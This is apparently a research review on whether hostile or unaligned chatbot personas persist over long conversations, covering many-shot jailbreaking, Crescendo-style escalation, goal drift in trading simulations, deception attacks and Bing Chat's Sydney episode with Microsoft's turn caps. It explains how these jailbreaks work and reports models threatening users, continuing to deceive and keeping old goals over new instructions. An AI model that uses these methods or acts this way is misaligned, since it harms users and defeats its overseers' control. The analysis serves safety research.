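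Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed power laws too. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), therefore treats the effect as a special case of in-context learning. If that is right, developers can't simply remove the effect, because models use the same ability to learn a translation style or a data format from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also needed fewer examples than smaller ones, as expected if larger models learn better from context.

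The variety of subjects also mattered. Bad answers on a single subject generally didn't lead the model to answer badly on a different one, but bad answers on a wide mix of subjects did. This fits the idea that a model infers what sort of speaker wrote the text it is continuing, since a person who misbehaves on every subject is probably malicious, while one who does so on a single subject may have a particular grievance.

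The results support the accumulated-evidence explanation, and examples have the same diminishing returns in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. But the results don't show whether the strengthening comes from the examples, the length of the context or the model's own replies. Every added example also made the context longer, and in the standard version of the experiment the examples appeared as the assistant's own replies.

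### Length without examples

If length alone can strengthen an unaligned persona, harmless filler should have some of the same effect. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a longer context could make models' safety behaviour less consistent even when the added text was harmless or meaningless.

This favours weakened restraint over a strengthened character, because meaningless text contains no hostile speaker and so can't be evidence that the model is one. It can only interfere with whatever normally makes the model refuse. A user could tell the two explanations apart by asking about the weather. A model that had taken on a hostile character might insult the user, while one with weakened restraint would give a friendly forecast, though it might comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

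Length raises refusal rates in some models and lowers them in others. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required several steps with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate at every length tested.

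The two models whose refusals changed most also got much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals had nothing to do with safety training. A model that starts refusing more or less often while also failing at harmless tasks seems confused, and confusion doesn't explain well why a persona would consistently express love or anger.

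Length could still strengthen an unaligned persona indirectly. If filler text weakens the rules that suppress the persona, fewer examples may be enough to elicit it.

### Replies in the model's own voice

Under the wearing-away explanation, a model's own replies play only a small role, because they hardly dilute the system prompt in Li and colleagues' theorem. Under the latest-message explanation, the replies matter only by influencing what the user writes next.

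Research on gradual escalation suggests that the model's own replies matter. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), by researchers at Microsoft, showed with a technique called Crescendo that a model's earlier answers can help lead it in small steps to behaviour it would refuse if asked for it directly. The paper compares this with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

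*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined how a model's own replies affect its activations. In some escalating conversations, the replies moved the model's internal representation of the exchange towards "harmless", while in others they made much less difference. The user in these conversations also asks for a little more each time, so these studies can't show how much the replies alone would shift the model.

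Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared how a user's claims and a model's own supposed replies affect its answers. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial statements, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. With nothing else in the context, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They switched in 18% of answers when the user supported the opposite view, and in 28% when that view appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

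The researchers had written the replies themselves and placed them in the assistant's turns, and that placement was apparently enough to give the replies extra weight. In mathematics and coding, however, a user's wrong suggestion did somewhat more damage than the model's supposed earlier mistakes.

The many-shot experiments also give mixed evidence on whether it matters where the examples appear. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that marked who was speaking, the curve shifted but its slope stayed much the same. Ackerman and Panickssery found a flatter slope on three of their four sets of questions when the bad answers were outside the assistant's official turns. Examples probably have some effect wherever they appear, and often a stronger one when the model reads them as its own replies.

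Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, compared the effect of a model's earlier replies with the effect of conversation length. They had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user messages from 150 real chat logs, with the original conversation in its context. Another model judged that 14.3% of the answers had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Some repeated a false fact or faulty code, and others stuck to the earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

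The researchers then took 96 of these cases and replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", as though it had written the filler.

This is good evidence that length didn't cause the errors, but part of the result was inevitable, because a model can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply that is no longer there. The judge was also only about 75% confident in its original findings, so some of them might have disappeared in a second run with the original replies. The most informative cases are the 39 in which the model had ignored a new instruction, because it could have done that with any history.

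### Carryover in 20-turn conversations

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of carryover, in which a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. Its framework, History-Echoes, covers refusal, sycophancy and hallucination (stating something false as fact). The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on two sets of questions for each behaviour.

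The researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and set of questions. They sorted the questions to put similar ones together, then used a run of consecutive questions as the user's turns in each conversation. Each conversation opened with a prewritten example of the right behaviour, such as a refusal. The model then wrote its own replies, which stayed in the context. The researchers identified refusals and sycophantic replies by searching for certain words, and hallucinations by comparing the answers with the correct ones. They checked 900 replies by hand and found that 6.5% of the automatic labels were wrong.

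They then counted how often each behaviour followed itself. These are the figures for SORRY-Bench, one of the two refusal sets, averaged over the three models:

| Previous reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 10% |
| Not a refusal | 33% | 67% |

A non-refusal followed another non-refusal 67% of the time, but followed a refusal only 10% of the time. Simhi and colleagues summarise this with the trace of the table, which is the probability of repeating a refusal (0.90) plus the probability of repeating a non-refusal (0.67), or 1.57. The trace would be 1 if the previous reply made no difference, because both rows would then be identical, and 2 if the model never switched between refusing and not refusing.

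The table describes a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. One can use it to calculate how long a single reply's influence should last. The two rows differ by 57 percentage points after one turn (67 minus 10), and each further turn multiplies the difference by 0.57, so after t turns it is 0.57ᵗ.

| Turns later | Chance of a non-refusal if the first reply was a non-refusal | If it was a refusal | Difference in percentage points |
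|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 10% | 57 |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 32 |
| 5 | 28% | 22% | 6 |
| 10 | 24% | 23% | Less than 1 |

After five turns, the gap in non-refusal rates between conversations that began with a non-refusal and those that began with a refusal shrinks to about 6% of its initial size (0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06). Both rates settle at about 23%. The chain therefore predicts that the effect of the first reply fades within a few turns.

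### How much of it comes from the order of the questions?

Even this may overstate the carryover, because the researchers had put similar questions next to each other. Suppose each conversation is entirely about weapons or entirely about insults, and the two subjects are equally common. A model that ignores the history refuses every question about weapons and half of the questions about insults. A refusal then follows a refusal 83% of the time. A non-refusal follows a non-refusal 50% of the time, because non-refusals occur only in conversations about insults. These two probabilities add up to a trace of 1.33, although no reply has influenced any other.

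Simhi and colleagues ran two further tests that help with this problem. In one, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring questions were usually unrelated. In the other, they used only Llama and looked at questions that had followed both kinds of previous reply, so the current question stayed the same while the model's previous behaviour varied. The last column of the table is the sum of the two probabilities they report for each set.

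| Behaviour and question set | Trace with similar questions together | Trace with shuffled questions | Trace for the same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
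| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling nearly removed the effect for refusal. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, which is plausible, since a model's answer about one subject is a weaker guide to its answer about another. But shuffling would have the same result if most of the original trace came from the sorting, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

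The same-question test is better, and it suggests that sorting explains much of the refusal result. SORRY-Bench's trace was 1.17 with the question held fixed, which would mean the previous reply made a difference of 17 points after one turn and about 3 after two. The sycophancy result weakened much less, perhaps because whether to agree with a user depends less on the subject. The comparison is rough, since the other columns average three models and the previous question could still vary along with the previous reply.

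No single explanation fully accounts for these results. The earlier conversation still had some influence when the question stayed the same, so the latest message can't explain everything. For refusals, though, the current question seems to have mattered much more than the previous reply, which fits the latest-message explanation. Refusals also tended to follow refusals, so any carryover can also help keep an assistant well-behaved.

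The two commercial models the researchers tested gave similar results for sycophancy. When the user was right but unsure, the trace was 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. When the user was wrong but confident, it was close to 1 for both. The researchers left out refusal because filters outside the models could have affected it.

Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the open-weight models for a cause. They averaged the activations at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal but at most 14 for hallucination. Across all 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles correlated with larger traces (0.78). They describe the model as geometrically trapped when the angle is large.

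Shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the carryover but left these angles almost unchanged, so a large angle alone can't be enough to trap a model. A large angle may mainly reflect how easy refusals are to tell apart from other replies, since they so often begin with an apology. The researchers say their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

### Persistence and deepening

The refusal chain can produce persistence but not deepening, where a behaviour becomes more extreme or harder to leave. With the original figures, a run of non-refusals lasts three turns on average and a run of refusals lasts ten, but the chance that a run ends is the same after ten turns as after one. The chain also has only two states, so it can't represent one non-refusal as worse than another.

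Other results do suggest that a behaviour can become harder for the model to leave. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had an effect beyond that of the most recent one, although a much smaller one. This could again be partly due to the sorting, since a long run of refusals is a sign that the conversation has reached a subject the model nearly always refuses.

Nam and colleagues avoided that problem by changing only how often the same mistake appeared. When it appeared once in the history, three small models' accuracy, averaged over six sets of questions, fell by 10% to 42%, depending on the model. When it appeared five times, accuracy fell by 24% to 62%. On a set of difficult science questions, the share of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers that matched the repeated mistake was 45% after two repetitions, 94% after five and 98% after ten.

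Here repetition clearly strengthened the behaviour, and the effect levelled off once the behaviour had little room to grow. The accumulated-evidence explanation predicts this pattern. A live conversation could also strengthen the behaviour if the model kept producing it, because each new reply would renew an influence that otherwise fades.

A model can give the same answer more reliably without giving a more extreme one. If a chatbot has been mildly rude for five turns, copying its earlier replies should make it more consistently mildly rude. A move from rudeness to threats needs another cause, possibly a user who keeps asking for more, as in gradual escalation.

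A model might also copy a trend. If each of its replies has been a little harsher than the last, the next should be harsher still. This would explain Bing Chat's growing hostility in the *Avatar* dispute. The idea remains a conjecture, because Simhi, Nam and their colleagues recorded whether a behaviour occurred but didn't rate how severe it was.

### An experiment that would separate the candidates

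*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the effect of a model's earlier answers separately from the effect of length, using an arithmetic task. The researchers gave a model a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong, while keeping the number of turns the same.

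Length had some effect, since models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer in the history was correct. Wrong answers in the history reduced accuracy further. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy from length alone but still made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by mistakes in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

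Reasoning may not protect a persona as well as it protects arithmetic, because a tone of voice has no right answer that the model can work out afresh on each turn. In Moore and colleagues' tests, more reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4's delusional replies.

A version for personas would end every conversation with the same message and change only the history. One history would be short, for comparison. The other three would be longer, with the same number of turns and tokens as each other. The first would add neutral filler. In the second, the user would quote 20 hostile replies from another chatbot. In the third, the same 20 replies would appear in the model's own turns. The table shows what each explanation predicts for these three, compared with the short history.

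| History | Accumulated evidence | Wearing away | Latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | No change | Rules in the system prompt weaken | No change |
| Hostile replies quoted by the user | More hostile | About the same as filler | No change |
| The same replies in the model's own turns | At least as hostile as when quoted | About the same as filler | No change |

The final message should sometimes be an ordinary question and sometimes a request that the model would normally refuse. If the filler changed only the answers to those requests, it would have weakened the model's restraint without creating a hostile character. Researchers should also rate how hostile each answer is, since a count of hostile answers would not show whether they became more hostile.

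The experiment would be more informative if it also compared histories of equal length containing 5, 10, 20 and 40 hostile replies, to see whether the effect keeps growing or levels off. It could also present the same hostile replies in two orders, from mildest to harshest and at random. If the rising order produced harsher answers, the model might be continuing the trend, or it might be responding mainly to the most recent replies, which would also be the harshest. A third order, with the harshest replies last but no steady rise before them, would help to separate these explanations.

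## Whether the character lasts once the pressure stops

Cleo Nardo argues that a bad character stays once it has appeared. If so, the character should outlast whatever brought it out. Researchers can test this by letting a conversation produce the character, then changing the subject, no longer encouraging it, and measuring it again several turns later. The earlier messages remain in the context, so the test would show whether ordinary conversation can outweigh them.

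Testing whether the character lasts requires a comparison with a conversation of equal length in which the unaligned character never appeared. It also requires checking more than one reply after the subject changes, since a character still present in the first reply may be gone by the tenth.

### Levelling off and getting stuck

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift from a set goal levelled off instead of growing without limit. They tested three open-weight models in conversations of up to ten turns, some of them with a user who kept asking for changes that conflicted with the original instructions. At each turn they measured the gap, D, between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. They then fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

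Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

If b is negative, the gap tends to move toward −a/b and settle around there. For example, with a = 2 and b = −0.2, the gap settles around 10. A gap of 15 would shrink by 1 on the next turn, and a gap of 5 would grow by 1.

This is evidence against runaway drift but not against getting stuck. Nardo's claim requires two levels where a conversation can settle, one near the assistant and one near the bad character, and a straight line allows only one. Random variation also tends to make b negative, because an unusually high reading is partly chance, so the next one will probably be lower. The pressure also never stopped in conversations where the user kept making conflicting requests.

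### Unrelated questions in the middle of coding sessions

*ContextEcho* comes closer to the test, using 57 long working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions came from 29 donors and ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. Much as Chen did, the researchers copied a session at chosen points, told the model to set the coding task aside, asked one unrelated question and discarded the copy. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into turns the same way.

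Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 (the model made personal claims without hedging) to 3 (the model answered fully as an assistant). The drift gap is the average rating after filler minus the average rating after the real session. When asked for its favourite programming language after filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it had no personal preferences. When asked after part of a coding session, it picked Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

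In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session, which had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as reading a file or running a command. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Among the 22 models measured at more than one point, the gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. The session came from Claude Code, so the other companies' models may have picked up Claude's manner from the transcript.

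The drift appeared early and didn't grow steadily. The researchers looked closely at the first 1,500 steps for four Claude models:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

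Most of these gaps have a margin of error of about 0.4, so small differences between rows mean little. Three of the models had drifted by step 25 and then stayed at roughly the same level for well over a thousand steps, while Opus 4.1 never drifted. When the researchers tested all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. Most of these tests gave the model a fixed-size window of text, which could have hidden slow growth, but when the researchers supplied the whole history, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to finish, plus or minus about 0.18.

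Compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary, didn't remove the drift either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 from just before to just after, which is too small to distinguish from no change. This is probably because the drift didn't depend on the details of a session. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated session, lowered the ratings about as much as the model's actual history. A summary of coding work is still text about coding work, so compaction leaves in place the kind of text that causes the shift.

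All this looks more like a change of tone at the start of a working session than a character gaining strength. The change was also mostly harmless, although none of the questions tested for hostility or deception. In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 on questions such as whether the model and the user were friends, and 0.42 on questions about favourite books or music, but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?". The models' answers about what they were barely changed, but they voiced opinions more readily, which some users would prefer. The practical problem was that some models, when told to output one command and nothing else, added explanations or wrote answers many times longer than they did after filler.

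The size of the shift is uncertain because it depends on which judge rates the answers. For Sonnet 5, the main judge's average gap across the corpus was 0.17, but averages from five judges of different model families ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. Newer models don't all drift less. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

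The main limitation for the one-way claim is that the researchers asked one question and then discarded the copy. Their results show that the shift can last for one reply after the subject changes, but not whether it would last for ten turns on an unrelated subject such as gardening.

### An insider trader turns back into an assistant

Lu and colleagues followed one conversation for longer. The first message assigned Qwen 3 32B the role of an information broker who helps clients with insider trading. The model accepted the role, and its position on the Assistant Axis fell well below the assistant's usual range. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, since the model had to invent a life story. But it rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research.

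After enough of these explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's range. The user then asked for help getting a fake passport. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but it refused this request in half of the runs.

The model did return to its usual character while the message that created the broker was still in the context. The user hadn't corrected the model or told it to drop the role. This single case refutes the claim that a model never returns by itself, but it is weak evidence of how often models do.

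The return was also incomplete, since the model still helped with the passport in the other half of the runs. The refusals are a little ambiguous, because Qwen might have refused a fake passport more often than a share tip at the start, too. A normal position on the axis also doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, pushing the same model's activations back towards the assistant end after a coding session didn't make its answers more assistant-like.

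Simhi and colleagues found something similar when a model switched between behaviours such as refusing and complying. On average, its activations moved only about 77% of the distance between the typical positions for the two behaviours. They interpret the shortfall as a trace of the earlier behaviour. Models may also tend to switch on borderline questions, which would produce intermediate activations regardless of the earlier behaviour.

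Other assigned characters have drifted back over longer conversations. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models played sarcastic or cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less adversarial, especially with the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer in all three. Each character moved towards its model's default style, as Lestat and HAL did in the experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. Sarcastic and cold characters are more like Sydney than a character who loves Python is, but a prompt assigned them and they didn't develop through an argument.

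### What "attractor" means

Lu and colleagues describe the assistant persona in the insider-trading case as an attractor, a mathematical term for a state that a system settles into from many starting points and returns to after a small push. The word can suggest that conversations also have dark attractors, which trap any model that gets too close to them.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, uses the word more loosely. They had two copies of the same model argue opposite sides of 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns per topic. They then converted each reply into a list of numbers, as Lu and colleagues did with user messages, and subtracted the average for each topic so that the numbers reflected how a model argued more than what it was arguing about.

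The debates began in much the same place but ended in different regions for different models, which Ko and Geiping call "attractor-like basins". They found similar regions when they gave the models neutral roles instead of opposing sides, and when they repeated some debates with different random choices.

Their main score for how well separated the regions are is less convincing than the repeat runs. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the formula works out as

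score = 1 + (neighbour's spread / own spread) + (distance between the centres)² / own spread

so it can never be below 1, and two identical regions would score 2. The models' scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight were below 2.

When different models debated each other, most moved part of the way towards their partner's region. On a scale from 0, where a model ends up against its own copy, to 1, where its partner ends up against its own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. The 17 pairs finished 24% closer together, on average, than the same models did when they debated their own copies. Models don't seem firmly stuck in their usual regions, since a new partner can move them this far.

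The study doesn't show a pull towards bad characters either. The regions differed in debating style. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 was the most negative and the quickest to rebut, and several models lapsed into flattery. Ko and Geiping didn't measure threats, deception or harmful advice. When the models weren't assigned sides, their stated opinions levelled off instead of growing more extreme.

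*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) has a more striking example of a lasting state. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached a state known as "spiritual bliss" in the first half of a dialogue between copies of the same model, and stayed there. Their messages became meditative and sometimes ended up as little more than symbols. Ko and Geiping mention a proposed explanation, in which each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received. If that is right, the state lasts because each copy keeps encouraging the other. Nobody has yet seen what happens when one of them makes an ordinary, unrelated request.

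### Do goals and concealment persist?

Most of the evidence so far concerns tone and refusals. An unaligned persona may also have aims or hide something, and could continue to do so after its manner returns to normal. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separates what a model says it believes from the actions it chooses, and compares each with and without the accumulated context. This distinction is useful here because either the stated beliefs or the actions could return to normal without the other.

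Experiments with simulated stock trading come closest to testing whether a change in a model's aims lasts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told models that they were managing a fund whose goal was to minimise carbon emissions. The models first had to pursue profit for a set period as a step towards that goal. The researchers then checked whether the models went back to buying low-emission shares and sold the ones they had bought for profit.

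Most models were worse at returning to their original goal the longer the temporary phase lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and returned almost perfectly even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In a harder version with continued pressure to pursue profit, the researchers also asked each model to state its goal at the end. The answers matched how the models had traded. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

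Context length again explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with enough repeats of one token to fill the same amount of context, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. The models seem to have been copying their own recent trades, as the accumulated-evidence explanation predicts.

These models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar simulations with newer ones. In one experiment, another model took over after GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten more steps. Most of the newer models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the shares left over from the temporary phase. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. A model's statement that it has returned to the correct goal is therefore weak evidence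 that it has undone what it did during the temporary phase.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. This is the clearest case of a model's own history overriding its instructions. But the model still received messages in the simulation urging it to pursue profit after the change, and it had no notice that its instructions were new, so continuing may have seemed sensible.

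There is even less evidence on whether concealment lasts. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports that some older models, told to deceive, kept deceiving when asked a follow-up question, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped after the first answer. The instruction to deceive was still in force, so even the results from the consistent models don't show that deception continues once the pressure stops.

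### Is the switch one-way?

The character generally doesn't last once the pressure stops. Qwen's broker mostly returned to the assistant after a few ordinary questions, and sarcastic characters softened over 100 turns. Some models may still keep a changed manner or goal in some conversations after the encouragement stops. The clingy stance in Chen's experiments persisted under neutral messages, and so did the leftover shares.

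Researchers can't tell from a short follow-up how long such a change lasts. In the invented example of the rude character, it took about 44 polite replies to cancel one rude one. If real models behave similarly, a researcher who stops after ten neutral turns would mistake a slow recovery for a permanent change.

None of these experiments developed a hostile or deceptive character through conversation and then measured its aims over dozens of turns without further pressure. Kevin Roose's account of Bing Chat is still the closest to such a test, but it covers one evening with a model that Microsoft has since retired. A better test would also have to measure more than tone and refusals, because a character that had learned to hide its aims would seem normal on both.

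## Turn limits, resets and ended conversations

The simplest way to get rid of an unaligned persona is to delete the conversation that produced it. A new chat starts with only the system prompt and the user's first message. In February 2023, Microsoft made all Bing Chat users start new chats by limiting the length of each conversation.

### Five turns, then thirty

Bing Chat launched with no limit on turns, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. On 17 February, the day after the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's transcript, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained the cap in a post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, repeating that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted users to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

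Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures understate the cap's likely effect because they leave out the conversations in between. Microsoft had earlier reported that 10% of conversations had 15 or more messages, which is more than five turns even if Bing's replies counted as messages. The cap would therefore have cut off about one conversation in ten, or more, to deal with what Microsoft soon described as "a handful of cases".

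Microsoft began to relax the limits after four days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other changes at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit | Launch |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Bing stops discussing itself |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | None announced |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | Choice of tones, clearer labelling of messages, a retrained model |
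| March | 10 | 120 | None announced |
| Spring | 15 | 150 | None announced |
| Spring, as a test | 20 | 200 | None announced |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None announced |

Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search and AI work, announced the last of these increases (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Some news reports gave the daily limit in sessions, but Microsoft counted turns. At every stage the daily limit allowed at least ten full-length conversations, so it did little to stop a determined user from starting again.

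Microsoft originally attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that the cap had risen to 15, and by June it was 30. Either Microsoft thought it had fixed the problem in some other way, or it had decided longer chats were worth the remaining risk.

### What else Microsoft changed

Bing Chat became much tamer after 17 February, but the cap was only one reason. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists three changes from that day: the two limits and a ban on discussing Bing itself.

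The ban covered many kinds of questions about Bing itself. In The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), a Bloomberg reporter describes thanking the chatbot for being so cheerful. Bing then suggested follow-up questions, including how it felt about being a search engine, and ended the conversation when she clicked on that one. When she asked if she could call it Sydney, it told her, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that even "How are you?" led to a refusal. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, found that Bing declined technical questions about its workings that it would have answered a week earlier.

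For short conversations, the ban probably mattered more than the cap. The threat to Marvin von Hagen almost certainly came in the first turn, and the exchange about lost memories took only five turns, so the cap would have allowed both. The ban would probably have prevented them, because both were about Bing itself. The ban didn't cover the dispute about the *Avatar* film's release date, but the cap would have ended that chat before Bing became openly irritated in its reply to the eighth message.

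In early March, Microsoft introduced a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words, search results and its own replies. This dealt with the fault that Mikhail Parakhin had blamed for Bing's behaviour in long arguments. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the rise to eight turns as a sign that the tags were working. At about the same time, Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones, and said it had changed some behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". Parakhin also announced a version of Bing with different post-training.

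With so many changes in two weeks, a fall in complaints can't show that the cap worked. A cap also prevents two-hour conversations, so nobody can publish a strange one, even if the model would still behave strangely in one. The rate of hostile replies at each turn, before and after each change, would be better evidence, but Microsoft's announcements didn't include it.

The later relaxation of the cap is better evidence of its effect than its introduction. If the five-turn limit had been the main thing suppressing Sydney, raising it sixfold should have brought the character back in ordinary long chats. But the best-known reappearances happened when people deliberately tried to revive it. This suggests that the labelling, the new post-training or the ban did much to suppress the character, though some milder failures in long sessions may have gone unreported.

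### What a cap should do in theory

If context accumulates as evidence for a character, a turn limit caps the amount of that evidence. With a five-turn limit, the model has at most four of its own earlier replies in context when it writes its last one. In the invented example used earlier for Bigelow and colleagues' formula, four in-character replies raise the persona's probability from 0.2% to only 5%. A 30-turn limit would allow 29 such replies, which would raise it to 89%.

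But the result depends heavily on the starting log odds. If a leading question or a search result about Sydney raises them from −6 to −3, four in-character replies would bring the probability to 50%. A turn cap is therefore poor protection against a character that starts strongly, though it works well against one that builds up slowly.

If the wearing-away explanation is right, the system prompt's rules should keep their influence in a short session, and so should any villain it describes, because the prompt remains a large part of the context. If Luz de Araujo and colleagues had restarted their conversations every five turns, the Lestat and HAL personas would have returned to full strength each time. A turn limit could therefore make matters worse for a companion app whose system prompt describes a jealous lover.

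If the latest message sets the character, a turn cap should not change the reply to any given message. Roose could have asked about a shadow self in his first turn. A cap would still interrupt a loop in which the user and the chatbot encourage each other. The invented loop described earlier would reach 2.6 times its starting intensity after five turns, compared with 6.7 times after ten. But the user could undo this benefit by opening a new chat and continuing at the same intensity.

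Under all three explanations, an unaligned persona can appear within five turns, and people did revive Sydney under Microsoft's limits with special prompts and web pages. A single web page can add more text about a character in one turn than an hour of chat would. Popular Science predicted that the cap would make step-by-step manipulation much harder, but that dedicated users would get around it.

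### Who paid for the cap

Many of Bing's users hated the restrictions. In *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Endicott mentions a backlash on social media. Some users said Bing's eccentricities had been the best thing about it. Microsoft said many people wanted longer chats so they could search more effectively.

Each restart also loses useful context. Someone who has spent three turns explaining a tax problem has to explain it again, which uses up part of the next session. Okemwa thought even 30 turns would be too few for technical users who wanted to produce long documents. Other losses came from wider changes to Bing's behaviour, not from session length. For example, Windows Latest's *Microsoft Bing Chat update* (2023) found that Bing could no longer create questionnaires.

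These drawbacks have grown as people give AI systems longer tasks. The main coding session in *ContextEcho* had 1,242 user turns. The same work would have taken 249 sessions under Microsoft's original cap.

### Long conversations without a cap

The companies have since made long conversations easier. In November 2025 Anthropic introduced compaction, which summarizes older text, in its Claude apps. Its *Release notes* (2026) say this allows "infinite-length conversations", with some exceptions. *ContextEcho* showed that summarizing the old text doesn't necessarily remove the drift that came with it.

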